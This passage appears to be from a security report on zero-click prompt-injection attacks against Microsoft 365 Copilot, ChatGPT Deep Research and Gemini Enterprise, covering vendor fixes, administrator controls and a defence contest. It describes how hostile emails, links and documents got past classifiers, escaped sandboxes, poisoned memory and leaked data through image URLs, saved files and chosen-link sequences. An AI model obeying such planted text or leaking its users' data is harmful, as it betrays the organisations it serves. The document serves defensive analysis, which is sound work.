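The customer also has no way to see what changed. Administrators normally check a repair by comparing the installed version of a program with the first safe version, but Microsoft's record for EchoLeak has a dash where the version number would go. OpenCVE reports on its page that there is currently no vendor fix or workaround, although Microsoft's full vector on the same page includes the code for an official fix. Vulnerability databases developed around software that people install, and they have no good place to record a repair like this.

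EchoLeak has a public record because Microsoft's Security Response Center (MSRC) issues vulnerability numbers for flaws in cloud services, a policy it announced in *Toward greater transparency* (2024). The notices contain little information. MSRC's notice for a 2026 Copilot flaw, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, states that Microsoft has fully mitigated the flaw, that users do not need to do anything, and that the notice exists for transparency. Abdullahi (2025), in *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, reports much the same message about EchoLeak.

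Microsoft may have repaired the link filter, the list of permitted image addresses, the Teams function, the classifier or several of these. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that remove certain links and images from incoming external content, but they cite no source. Which part Microsoft repaired matters because closing the Teams function would stop Aim's route but leave any similar function open, while fixing the link filter would also stop attacks that used the same gap with a different relay.

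The April attempt shows why a buyer might want to know. Microsoft found the remaining problems itself, but if it had stopped in April, customers could not have told that the repair was incomplete. A customer can try Aim's published attack on its own accounts, but a failed attempt shows only that this version of the attack no longer works.

### The option to exclude outside email

Ravia's claim that no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak also helped Aim's sales, since his article recommends Aim's guardrails as protection. SC Media quoted an outside expert, Ensar Seker of the security firm SOCRadar, who advised organisations to stop tools like Copilot from taking in external email. Reddy and Gujral wrote a few months later that Microsoft's patches had "reportedly" introduced options to do this.

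On 15 April 2025, Microsoft listed a planned control that would let administrators decide which emails Copilot could use for summaries (Ferreira, 2025, *Controls for XPIA risk from external emails in Copilot Chat*). Microsoft promised "deterministic protection against XPIA attacks from unfamiliar domains", with a preview in May and release in June. The listing does not show that anyone could use the control. Even on schedule, the preview would have arrived in the same month that Microsoft finished its repair.

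In June 2025 Microsoft began previewing a different option, which stops Copilot from using emails with a sensitivity label such as "confidential". It would not have blocked Aim's email, because it checks the label and not the sender, but it could have limited what the attacker received by keeping labelled emails out of the context.

The control that matches Seker's advice came a year later. Microsoft's notice *MC1301714* (2026), first published on 5 May, describes a rule that stops Copilot from citing, summarising or drawing on email from outside the organisation. The preview began in June 2026, and the rule is off unless an administrator turns it on. Microsoft scheduled general release for January 2027 but postponed it in November 2026 to June 2027.

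Ravia's claim therefore seems right for the months when EchoLeak worked, unless withholding Copilot from staff counts as a setting. His commercial interest is a reason to check the claim, but Microsoft's schedule supports it.

The new rule works in preview. Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a test in which Copilot could no longer find a message from Google that was still in the inbox. The rule also covers mail that arrived before the administrator turned it on, so the same question can get a different answer once the rule is on. It checks the sender's domain against the organisation's list of domains and ignores the wording of the email, so Aim's trick of writing to the human reader would not have helped against it.

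Some outside email is valuable, so Office 365 IT Pros suggest applying the rule only to likely targets such as executives. They found that it treats mail from an organisation's other Microsoft 365 environments as external, even when they are formally linked. Copilot's answers at a ministry would therefore leave out mail from agencies that run separate environments. As Microsoft describes it, the rule covers only external email, so it would not stop hostile text in a shared document or in a message from a colleague's hijacked account.

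Government buyers may wait even longer. Microsoft's roadmap entry for the rule, *RM561552* (2026), lists the worldwide commercial cloud but none of the separate government clouds. The weaker option, which relies on sensitivity labels, has already launched in all three government clouds, according to Microsoft's *RM501591* (2025).

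## The Microsoft Copilot flaws of 2026

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the Aim team that had found EchoLeak kept testing Copilot. On 3 December 2026, the team published three more attack chains under the name ReLeak. Like EchoLeak, each begins with an unread email that Copilot's search adds to its context when the recipient asks an ordinary work question.

Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft had changed its defences since 2025, but its injection classifier stopped none of the three chains. Colantuoni (2026) reports in *ReLeak: furto di dati tramite Microsoft 365 Copilot* that Copilot refused direct orders but accepted instructions that looked like legitimate requests. Aim's email had got through in much the same way, because it was worded as advice to its recipient.

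The 2026 attacks got data out in more varied ways. In EchoLeak, the researchers could use only the text of Copilot's answer. This time the team used Copilot's ability to save documents and its ability to run program code.

### An image fetched by Bing

The image route (CVE-2026-124115) most closely resembles EchoLeak. The stolen text was again carried out in the address of a picture that the browser loaded automatically. The browser sent its request to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which passed the text on when it fetched the picture from the attacker's server, as Teams had done in EchoLeak.

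Bing had already served as a relay in SearchLeak, an attack on Copilot that Microsoft fixed in June 2026. Antipov (2026) notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, that SearchLeak needed a click from the victim. Cato reported its three flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, less than three months after the SearchLeak fix.

There is an innocent explanation for this. SearchLeak depended on three weaknesses in a row, and repairing any one would have broken the chain, so Microsoft could have stopped the attack without changing Bing. Microsoft's one-line public description, "missing authentication for critical function", does not make clear which weakness it repaired. A customer who read in June that Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak could not have known whether the relay was still there.

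Microsoft repaired the image route, the most familiar of the three, on 15 November. It took the longest to close, 87 to 109 days from Cato's report, depending on when in the three-week window Cato sent it.

### A link in a saved file

In the file route (CVE-2026-124132), Copilot wrote a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential text in its address, and saved it in OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's background processing then followed the link. In Cato's tests the data arrived one to eight minutes after the chat ended, although the user never opened the file, according to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026).

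Several of the safeguards that Aim had to work around in 2025 do not block this route. A content security policy restricts only the browser, and no browser made the request. A filter that removes links from Copilot's displayed answers does not catch a link inside a document unless Microsoft applies it there too. The customer's network logs would presumably have contained no trace of the leak, since the file and the request were both on Microsoft's servers. A suspicious employee could not have stopped the leak by closing the chat.

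The attack did leave the file behind, so an administrator who knew what to look for could search OneDrive and SharePoint for documents made by Copilot that link to unfamiliar sites.

Microsoft repaired this flaw on 11 November, 83 to 105 days after the report.

### Code in a sandbox without a network

Language models are unreliable at calculation, so Copilot has a code interpreter. When a user asks for a chart or a sum, the model writes a short program, runs it, and reads the result. The program runs in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from everything else. According to Antipov, Microsoft promises in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves these sandboxes.

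Cato's researchers got a program to send confidential data from the sandbox straight to an outside server without using a picture, link or relay (CVE-2026-78501). Microsoft fixed this flaw first, on 17 September, 28 to 50 days after it was reported.

An official assessing Copilot in the spring of 2026 could reasonably have ruled out this exit route after reading the documentation. But documentation describes the vendor's intended design, and only attempts to break the sandbox can test whether it holds. Agents that customers build in Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, though Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected them.

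### What is known about the scores and the victims

Microsoft first gave the code flaw a CVSS score of 7.4 and later raised it to 8.6, according to Antipov, who could not confirm scores for the image and file flaws. Faisal found that two of the three CVE numbers were still marked "reserved", which means that their full records had not yet appeared. He also reports that Microsoft rated the code flaw "Critical" on its own severity scale, which is separate from CVSS, where 8.6 counts as "High".

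Antipov does not give the vectors behind the two numbers, but they fit the disagreement over what counts as user interaction. Suppose that a scorer marks scope as changed, harm to confidentiality as high, and everything else as it was for EchoLeak, with no harm to integrity. The impact is then 3.993. If the attack needs no user interaction, the weight for that entry is 0.85, and if it does, the weight is 0.62:

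Interaction required: 1.08 × (3.993 + 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62) = 7.37, which rounds up to **7.4**

No interaction: 1.08 × (3.993 + 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85) = 8.51, which rounds up to **8.6**

Microsoft may have first counted the employee's question to Copilot as user interaction and later decided not to. This is a guess, because other combinations of answers also produce scores of 7.4 and 8.6.

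When it published, Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks. Faisal's subheading attributes this statement to Microsoft, but the article attributes it to Cato. The source matters because Microsoft, not Cato, would hold the useful logs for the file and code routes.

Microsoft made all three fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Pixel Magazine is therefore slightly wrong to describe the problem as solved for anyone who keeps Microsoft 365 up to date.

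### SearchLeak: a link that speaks for the user

Other Copilot attacks published in 2026 did not start with an email retrieved by Copilot's search. SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which the data security company Varonis found in Copilot's enterprise search, required the victim to click one link. It could steal data including login codes, email messages and meeting details (Taler, *SearchLeak*, 2026).

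TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* describes the three weaknesses. First, Copilot treated text in the link's address as a prompt. Second, a race condition, an error in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first, occurred while the page was displaying the answer. Third, Bing would fetch an outside address, which got the data past the content security policy.

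SearchLeak differs from EchoLeak in its entry point. EchoLeak's instructions arrived in an outside email, which software can identify and then label or exclude. SearchLeak's instructions arrived through a link that put them in the place meant for the user's own words. Keeping outside email away from Copilot would not have stopped SearchLeak, and neither would perfectly separating documents from user instructions.

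Employees are usually taught to check where a link leads, but this also offers less protection here because the link led to a Microsoft address. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) warns that phishing filters may miss the link for the same reason.

TechRadar gives SearchLeak a score of 10 out of 10. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that Microsoft's published score is 7.5. Microsoft separately labels the flaw "Critical", and the 10 may come from confusing that label with the score. The 7.5 is also odd, because Microsoft marked the attack as needing no user interaction, though it requires a click. Counting the click would lower the score to 6.5.

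### CoSnitch: poisoned memory

In August Varonis published CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), an attack on the consumer Copilot chatbot that also began with a malicious link. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that the attack chain included persistent memory poisoning and that Microsoft had repaired the flaw on its servers. Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 35* (2026) gives the score as 8.8.

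Many assistants store notes about a user and bring them into later conversations. If an attacker can write to those notes, the attacker's text may reappear in chats unrelated to the original link. Fixing the flaw stops new poisoning but does not by itself remove text the attacker has already stored, so the vendor or the user also has to delete it.

CoSnitch is weak evidence about Microsoft 365 Copilot because it concerns a different product, the consumer chatbot. It is more relevant to organisations whose staff use both the chatbot and the paid assistant.

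### ChatMate: a live channel to the attacker

Aim's researchers had to decide in advance what their email would ask for, and could not see what Copilot had found. ChatMate (CVE-2026-32193, scored 8.8) removed these limits. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack that starts when a user asks Copilot about a malicious document. The document makes Copilot run code, which escapes the sandbox and gives the attacker a connection to the victim's Copilot. The attacker can then type a prompt, read the whole answer and decide what to ask next, with no further action from the victim.

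Lahav, who works for Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of a data security company, calls this remote prompt execution. He presents ChatMate as the first publicly documented case, but concedes that Varonis's earlier attack, Reprompt, worked in a closely related way, with each new instruction depending on the last reply. His narrower claim is that Reprompt used an internet connection that Copilot was supposed to have, while ChatMate made one by breaking out of the sandbox. The distinction is fair and matters to buyers, because an administrator can in principle switch off an intended feature.

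As another safeguard, Copilot refused code that appeared to be probing its surroundings. It judged code by its apparent purpose, and Lahav's team found a reliable way to make hostile code look harmless. Aim had used the same principle to get past the injection classifier.

Villamil (2026) reports in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* that Rubrik found the flaw in February 2026 and Microsoft repaired it by mid-March. Lahav's opening account describes a path to the victim's Microsoft 365 data. Joe Hladik, head of Rubrik Zero Labs, said in Villamil's article that the flaw could have given an attacker control over hundreds, thousands or many more files, depending on how much the organisation stored. Hladik also thinks the technique could work on other companies' copilots.

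Microsoft therefore knew by March that hostile code could defeat the sandbox's isolation, and by 20 August Cato had reported another way of getting data out of it. The two attacks may have exploited different weaknesses, but both showed that buyers could not rely on the promise of no network traffic.

PromptArmor, another security company, describes a similar failure in Copilot Cowork, an agent that can work with a user's mail, files and chat history. *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes an attack that starts with a malicious "Skill", an add-on for the agent, which could read commands from an attacker's server and send back any data the agent could access.

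### Has there been too little progress?

The table sets these flaws beside EchoLeak. The ranges for ReLeak reflect the three-week window in which Cato made its reports.

| Flaw | Entry | What the victim does | Exit route | Days to repair, or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (2025) | Email | Asks a work question | Image relayed by Teams | About 90–150 |
| ReLeak, image | Email | Asks a work question | Image relayed by Bing | 87–109 |
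| ReLeak, file | Email | Asks a work question | Link in a saved file, followed by Microsoft's servers | 83–105 |
| ReLeak, code | Email | Asks a work question | Code that contacts the attacker's server | 28–50 |
| SearchLeak | Link | Clicks it | Request relayed by Bing | Repaired in June 2026 |
| CoSnitch (consumer Copilot) | Link | Opens it | Leak combined with poisoned memory | Repaired by 19 August 2026 |
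| ChatMate | Document | Asks Copilot about it | Live connection from the broken sandbox | At most about 42, from discovery |

Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The table supports this on the entry side, where an unread email was enough in both 2025 and 2026, with the classifier in place each time. The image route also supports it, because a Microsoft service again fetched an outside address for a request that began in a Copilot answer.

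Microsoft did better on repair times for two of the flaws. It closed the code route in under two months and ChatMate in about six weeks at most, compared with three to five months for EchoLeak. Repairs to the image and file routes took about as long as EchoLeak's may have, so they show no clear improvement.

Microsoft's rule against using outside email was already in preview when Cato made its reports. If the rule works as Microsoft describes, it would have kept the ReLeak email out of Copilot's context in any organisation that had turned it on, and all three routes would have failed. This is progress, but the rule would not have stopped SearchLeak's link or ChatMate's document.

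Faisal, Antipov and Pixel Magazine do not quote any reply from Microsoft to Cato's verdict. Faisal reports only that Microsoft told customers in its advisory that they don't need to take any action.

The number of flaws found is poor evidence of whether Copilot has become more or less secure, because it depends on how hard people look. EchoLeak took Aim's researchers months of study. For ReLeak, Antipov reports, Cato's staff directed AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Finding three chains where there had been one could mean that Copilot got worse, or only that flaws became easier to find. Attackers can use AI agents too, so easier searching puts customers at greater risk even if Copilot is no weaker.

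The number of known flaws also depends on what a vendor discloses. Microsoft's policy is to assign CVE numbers to cloud flaws, and Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026) records three in Copilot that it published on 7 May 2026. A vendor that fixed such flaws without announcing them would look safer. Microsoft found some of the flaws itself. STAR Labs (2026) lists one with a severity score of 9.8, higher than EchoLeak's, and credits it to two Microsoft employees.

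Outside firms that sell security products found all the named attacks. Cato sells AI security, Varonis and Rubrik sell data security, and Rubrik announced new tools for governing AI agents the same week it presented ChatMate. These firms benefit from memorable names and gloomy conclusions. There is little reason to doubt the flaws themselves, since Microsoft assigned them numbers and fixed them. But the firms' commercial interest does affect what they publish, and they rarely write blog posts about failed attacks on Copilot.

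Cato's agents met refusals, so Cato should know roughly how many attempts failed for each success. Publishing that figure and repeating the same attempts after each fix would measure progress better than disclosing another named flaw.

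## Zero-click attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini

Other vendors' assistants can have the same weakness as Copilot if they read private mail, take in text from strangers and can send data out. In June 2025, the month EchoLeak became public, researchers reported such flaws to OpenAI and Google. Changing vendors would therefore not have removed the risk, which matters to bodies such as Congress that have approved ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

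### ShadowLeak

Deep Research is a mode of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT that works as an agent, choosing its own steps towards a goal. It reads sources on a user's topic for 5 to 30 minutes, then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail, so a single run can read private mail and open public web pages. *ShadowLeak* describes how researchers at the security company Radware exploited this combination.

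Their test inbox held two relevant emails. One concerned personnel matters and contained an employee's name and address. The other came from the attacker and looked like a follow-up about a staff restructuring. The user asked Deep Research to go through the day's mail for information about a new employee process. The agent read both emails, took the name and address from the first, and opened a URL on the attacker's server that included them. It did not ask the user to confirm, and nothing appeared on the screen.

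Aim's researchers had to write an email that Copilot's search would select from a whole mailbox. An attacker using ShadowLeak had an easier task, because the user had told the agent to read that day's mail.

The attack took several attempts. The agent refused a plain request to send personal data to an outside address, and refused again when the email presented the request as the user's own wish. It also treated the attacker's address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. The researchers then found out which browsing tool the agent had and aimed the email at that tool, which worked some of the time. ChatGPT displayed part of its reasoning, which helped them see what each layer of the system was doing.

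OpenAI's restrictions did not give the same result every time, so the researchers had the agent try again after a failure. Retrying can make such restrictions much less effective. If a check independently blocks each bad request 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

Even when a request went through, the agent would not put readable personal data into the address. This safeguard depended on what the data looked like rather than where it came from, so the researchers got past it by having the agent encode the data first. The software handling the request then received a string with no recognisable name in it.

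Radware reports that the final version succeeded in 100% of repeated tests but doesn't say how many tests it ran. If all *n* tests succeed, the 95% lower confidence bound on the true success rate is 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 74% for ten tests and 97% for a hundred. The tests also covered a case that favoured the attacker, in which the user's request led the agent straight to the hostile email. Nobody has published a success rate for varied requests and crowded inboxes. However, several versions of the email worked, so the result did not depend on a single wording.

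The researchers reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports for vendors, and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling them and acknowledged it on 3 September. The researchers made it public on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

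### Requests that leave from the provider's servers

In EchoLeak, the employee's browser requested the picture that carried the stolen text, which security engineers call a client-side exit route. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers made the request, which they call a service-side or provider-side exit route.

Radware says an agency's web gateways, monitoring software on staff computers and browser policies cannot see or stop a leak from the AI provider's servers. The stolen email may never cross the agency's network, since it can pass directly from Google's servers to OpenAI's.

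The contrast with EchoLeak is a little less sharp than this suggests, because EchoLeak's detour through Teams would have looked like ordinary traffic. A client-side route still gives the agency a record to examine, and it has to get past the browser's restrictions. ChatGPT already limited the sites its answers could load images from, but the researchers found no comparable limit on the addresses Deep Research could open.

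Two of the three ReLeak routes in Copilot were also provider-side, so this type of attack is not limited to OpenAI. It becomes more likely as vendors let assistants browse, run code and process files on the vendors' own machines.

An agency can still decide whether to connect a mailbox to the assistant, and it can screen incoming mail. Radware suggests removing invisible text from emails before an agent reads them, but considers this much less effective than monitoring whether the agent's actions match the user's request. Radware had a commercial reason to prefer monitoring, because it was preparing to sell a product for protecting agents. But its doubts about removing invisible text are sound, because an attacker can put instructions in ordinary visible prose, as Aim did.

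To investigate a suspected leak, the agency would need the provider's records of every address the agent opened for its staff. Before signing a contract, a buyer can ask whether the provider keeps these records, how long it keeps them, and whether customers can read them.

### A bypass of OpenAI's defences

OpenAI responded to attacks that hide stolen text in a link by letting ChatGPT open an address only exactly as it had received it. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, by one of the ShadowLeak researchers, shows why this restriction was not enough.

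An attacker can get around a rule against altering addresses by supplying many complete addresses and leaving the agent to choose among them. The attacker's server records which addresses the agent opens, so the sequence of choices carries information even though the agent alters no address. A choice among *N* addresses conveys up to log₂ *N* bits, so a choice among 32 conveys up to five bits, enough to identify a letter of the alphabet. Closing this channel requires restricting which addresses the agent may open.

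Radware reported the ZombieAgent flaw on 26 September 2025, eight days after ShadowLeak became public. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on 30 September, so ZombieAgent has some confirmation from outside Radware. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the report, and Radware (2026) announced it on 8 January.

The second repair bars the agent from opening links that arrive in emails, except some that are already well known, according to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, a summary of other outlets' reports. This is a better rule because it limits the attacker's choice of destination. The exception needs the same scrutiny as Copilot's list of permitted image addresses.

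Another part of the attack poisoned ChatGPT's memory, as CoSnitch later did with the consumer Copilot. OpenAI had prevented ChatGPT from using memory in a chat that was already using a connected service such as Gmail, but not from using a connected service after memory. A hostile file could therefore store an instruction in memory that made ChatGPT read the attacker's email before answering each later message. This part was not zero-click, because the user had to share the file with ChatGPT once.

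Radware also demonstrated how the attack could spread. The agent collected addresses from the victim's inbox and sent them to the attacker's server, which could then email the same hostile message to everyone on the list. In a ministry, the list would include colleagues and officials in other departments.

### GeminiJack

GeminiJack is the Google case that most resembles EchoLeak. It affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of AI tools for large organisations, and Vertex AI Search, a platform customers use to build their own search services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Noma Security, an AI security firm, found the flaw in June 2025 and told Google the same day.

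In GeminiJack, the attacker placed instructions in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document, which the victim did not have to open. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* explains that an ordinary search by an employee was enough to trigger the attack. Gemini then put the data it found into the address of an image, and the employee's browser sent the data out when it loaded the image, as a Noma researcher describes in TechNadu's *New AI-Native Threat*. The attack was therefore client-side, like EchoLeak, and a network monitor at the victim's organisation could have recorded a request to an unfamiliar server.

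Google had resolved the flaw by November 2025 but gave no technical details of the repair, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. The public account of how the attack worked comes from Noma, which sells AI security. Google's fix supports the main claim but not every detail of that account.

| Flaw | What the user does | What sends the data out | Time from report to repair |
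|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Copilot) | Asks a work question | The user's browser, through Teams | Three to five months |
| GeminiJack (Gemini Enterprise) | Runs a search | The user's browser | Under six months |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT) | Asks for research on recent mail | OpenAI's servers | About seven weeks |
| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT) | Asks for help with Gmail | OpenAI's servers | 81 days |

Buyers will find it hard to judge Google's own safeguards. AI Agent Index's *Gemini Enterprise*, an entry in a catalogue hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a screening tool, Model Armor, that checks users' prompts and Gemini's responses and blocks suspicious ones by default. GeminiJack's instructions arrived in emails and documents, which are neither prompts nor responses. The entry reports finding no published safety evaluations or third-party testing, though Google may have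 done such work privately.

Google hardened Gemini after Nassi and colleagues showed in 2025 that calendar invitations could manipulate it. The Hacker News reports that Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach then got round the new defences with a hostile notification on an Android phone. The attack could make Gemini's voice assistant open windows in the victim's home or pull the phone into a video call. Google has fixed this flaw too. SafeBreach lists no CVE number for it, and there is no evidence that anyone used it in a real attack. Adam Gavish of Google's security team writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on."

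Anthropic has had the same trouble. Four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, and Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, was among the targets, according to Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026).

### Evidence of real attacks

All of these attacks were demonstrations by researchers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) sorts evidence about attacks into four levels, which help separate demonstrations from incidents. Level A is a controlled experiment, level B is a weakness observed in an unmodified real system, level C is a confirmed malicious artefact or real compromise, and level D is conjecture. ShadowLeak reaches level B at most, since the product was real but the theft was staged.

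Prompt injection attempts also occur outside the laboratory. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources and confirmed about 15,300 hidden or open instructions to AI systems. In the main collection, site owners had placed about four-fifths of them, often to identify AI systems or keep them away from their content. The instructions appeared on about eight pages in a million. In tests on 13 models, smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the input preserved the page's structure.

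In April 2026, Google published similar results from its own scan. It found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, and instructions meant to deter AI agents. The few attempts at data theft were crude. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the initial count may have been very small.

Both scans searched for known phrases, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, so they would have missed text like Aim's, which read as ordinary advice. They also covered public web pages, not the private mail that office assistants read.

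In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reported that sellers on criminal forums were offering tools that plant hidden instructions in emails, PDF files and calendar invitations, from about $150 a month. The security company called the techniques experimental and had not seen criminals use the email version regularly or on a large scale. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that by October the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails with hidden instructions, written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. A few days later, *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) warned the public about the same trend. These emails prove that criminals are attempting such attacks, but not that an assistant has obeyed and given up an organisation's data.

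Criminals have also targeted other AI systems. Proofpoint describes a scam page that Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found earlier in 2026. The page contained hidden text meant to persuade an AI advertisement reviewer to approve it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments.

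The best-documented attempt to obtain data comes from a legitimate company, the Chinese cloud provider Alibaba Cloud. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company said in December 2026 it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described the prompts as part of its anti-abuse measures.

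Reports that attackers "use AI" often describe attackers misusing a model themselves rather than attacking a victim's assistant. Google Cloud, for example, describes attackers who jailbroke a model by giving it the false role of a security expert so that it would help them look for flaws in routers.

*Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email*, published by the security company Darktrace in May 2026, said that prompt injection had only a handful of documented victims. No public report up to early December 2026 appears to identify a state that used the technique to take data from a named government body. Such a theft could have gone unnoticed, however, because an attack like ShadowLeak leaves its main traces with the provider, and the victim may have nothing to report beyond an odd email that nobody opened.

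## Two experiments on defending an email assistant

Controlled tests give better evidence than incident reports about which defences work. Microsoft researchers have led two such tests, which cover the main ways to protect an assistant that reads email. In a public contest, they put filters around a model and invited outsiders to get past the filters. In a laboratory system called FIDES, they assumed that a hostile email would sometimes fool the model, and used fixed rules to limit what the model could do next.

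### The LLMail-Inject contest

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) describe the contest in *LLMail-Inject*. Contestants could attack a simulated email assistant only by emailing its user. The simulated user then asked for a summary of recent messages or asked a question about a particular subject. An attack succeeded if it made the assistant send an email with specified contents to a specified address. The assistant could send email through a tool, which is a function that the surrounding software runs when the model calls it. Contestants could not see the assistant's replies or the tool's exact name, but the contest site showed them which steps had worked after each attempt, and there was no penalty for failing.

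The contest gave its attackers a way to get data out, whereas Aim's researchers had to find one in Copilot. The contest therefore tested the filters and the model, but not the ways data could leave the system.

The organisers tried four defences separately and then all four together. Spotlighting marks outside text, for example by replacing its spaces with a random string, and tells the model not to obey anything marked. Prompt Shield is an injection classifier that Microsoft offers to developers. An LLM judge is a language model that checks the email for injections. TaskTracker compares the model's internal activations before and after it reads outside text, and raises an alarm if the change suggests the model has drifted from the user's task.

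The organisers set the detectors to flag fewer than 5% of harmless texts. At 5%, an official who receives 100 harmless messages a day would lose five of them.

They combined the five defence settings with four kinds of user request and two models, Microsoft's Phi-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to make 40 challenges. The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions from 292 teams. A second phase that spring added 110 teams and 90,916 submissions. Many submissions were repeats, so the total of 461,640 contains 208,095 different texts.

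### How often the attacks succeeded

Fewer than 1% of the submissions in the main phase met every condition, in large part because of the detectors. They flagged about 21,400 emails that had made the model send exactly the required message and missed about 3,000. Emails that manipulated the model were also easier to detect. The model had called the tool in response to 19% of the flagged emails, compared with 4% of those that passed.

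The success rate per submission is a poor guide to an organisation's risk, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also measured what share of the teams that attempted a challenge eventually solved it. In the challenge most like EchoLeak, teams had to make the assistant find a profit forecast in another email and send it out. When the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini, 60% of teams succeeded against the classifier, 53% against spotlighting, 44% against TaskTracker, 32% against the LLM judge and 17% against all the defences together.

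The table gives the average number of attempts that successful teams made before their first success in the main phase.

| What the user asked for | Classifier | TaskTracker | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of the two latest emails | 157 | 224 | 677 |
| A summary of the ten latest emails | 49 | 129 | 225 |
| An answer about a project, from the ten most relevant emails | 46 | 86 | 518 |
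| An answer about a budget, with a figure to steal | 55 | 165 | 535 |

These averages leave out teams that gave up, and a few very persistent teams pull them upwards. Even so, they show that attackers had to do several times as much work to get past the judge as to get past the classifier. The judge is also more expensive for the defender to run, since a language model has to read every message.

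The attack needed the most attempts on the request with only two emails, even though one of them was always the attacker's. GPT-4o-mini was more likely to obey a hostile email when it had more text in its context. This is a problem for office assistants, which are useful because they draw on many messages at once.

For the second phase, the organisers updated the classifier and TaskTracker, rewrote the judge's instructions, added warnings to the model's own instructions, and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks. No submission then beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences in place. This is the best result for filters in the contest, but it covers only the two summary requests. Because the organisers changed so much at once, they cannot tell which change mattered most. A patient attacker might also still succeed. Even if all 110 new teams tried to beat the full set of defences and failed,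 the true success rate could be as high as 2.7% per team at the usual 95% confidence level.

The attackers had also improved. The updated classifier caught 68% of the first phase's emails that had made the model call the tool, but only 49% of the second phase's. The share caught by the judge fell from 99.4% to 96.5%.

After the contest, the team replayed the contestants' attacks, with no filter in place, on models the contestants had never targeted. The attacks worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5. They also worked 32% of the time on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, which had let through fewer than 5% of attacks in earlier tests. Those tests use a few hundred attacks written to fixed templates, so a model can do well on them and still be unprepared for attackers who write like colleagues.

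A later revision of the paper adds a test with newer models. The team had GPT-5.4 write 500 attacks from a list of techniques that had worked in the contest. Ninety succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and ten (2%) against the stronger GPT-5.2. The team did not let the attacker revise failed attacks, so the 2% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

### Why a 1% miss rate is not reassuring

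Suppose that a filter misses 1% of hostile emails. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

With 459 attempts it passes 99%. A ministry with a few thousand staff could receive that many in a morning.

The 63% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. A hundred copies of the same email would have a lower chance of success, because a filter that blocks one copy will probably block them all. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better than 63%, because each attempt is more likely to succeed than the last. Once an attack gets through, the attacker can also send it to other people whose assistant has the same filter.

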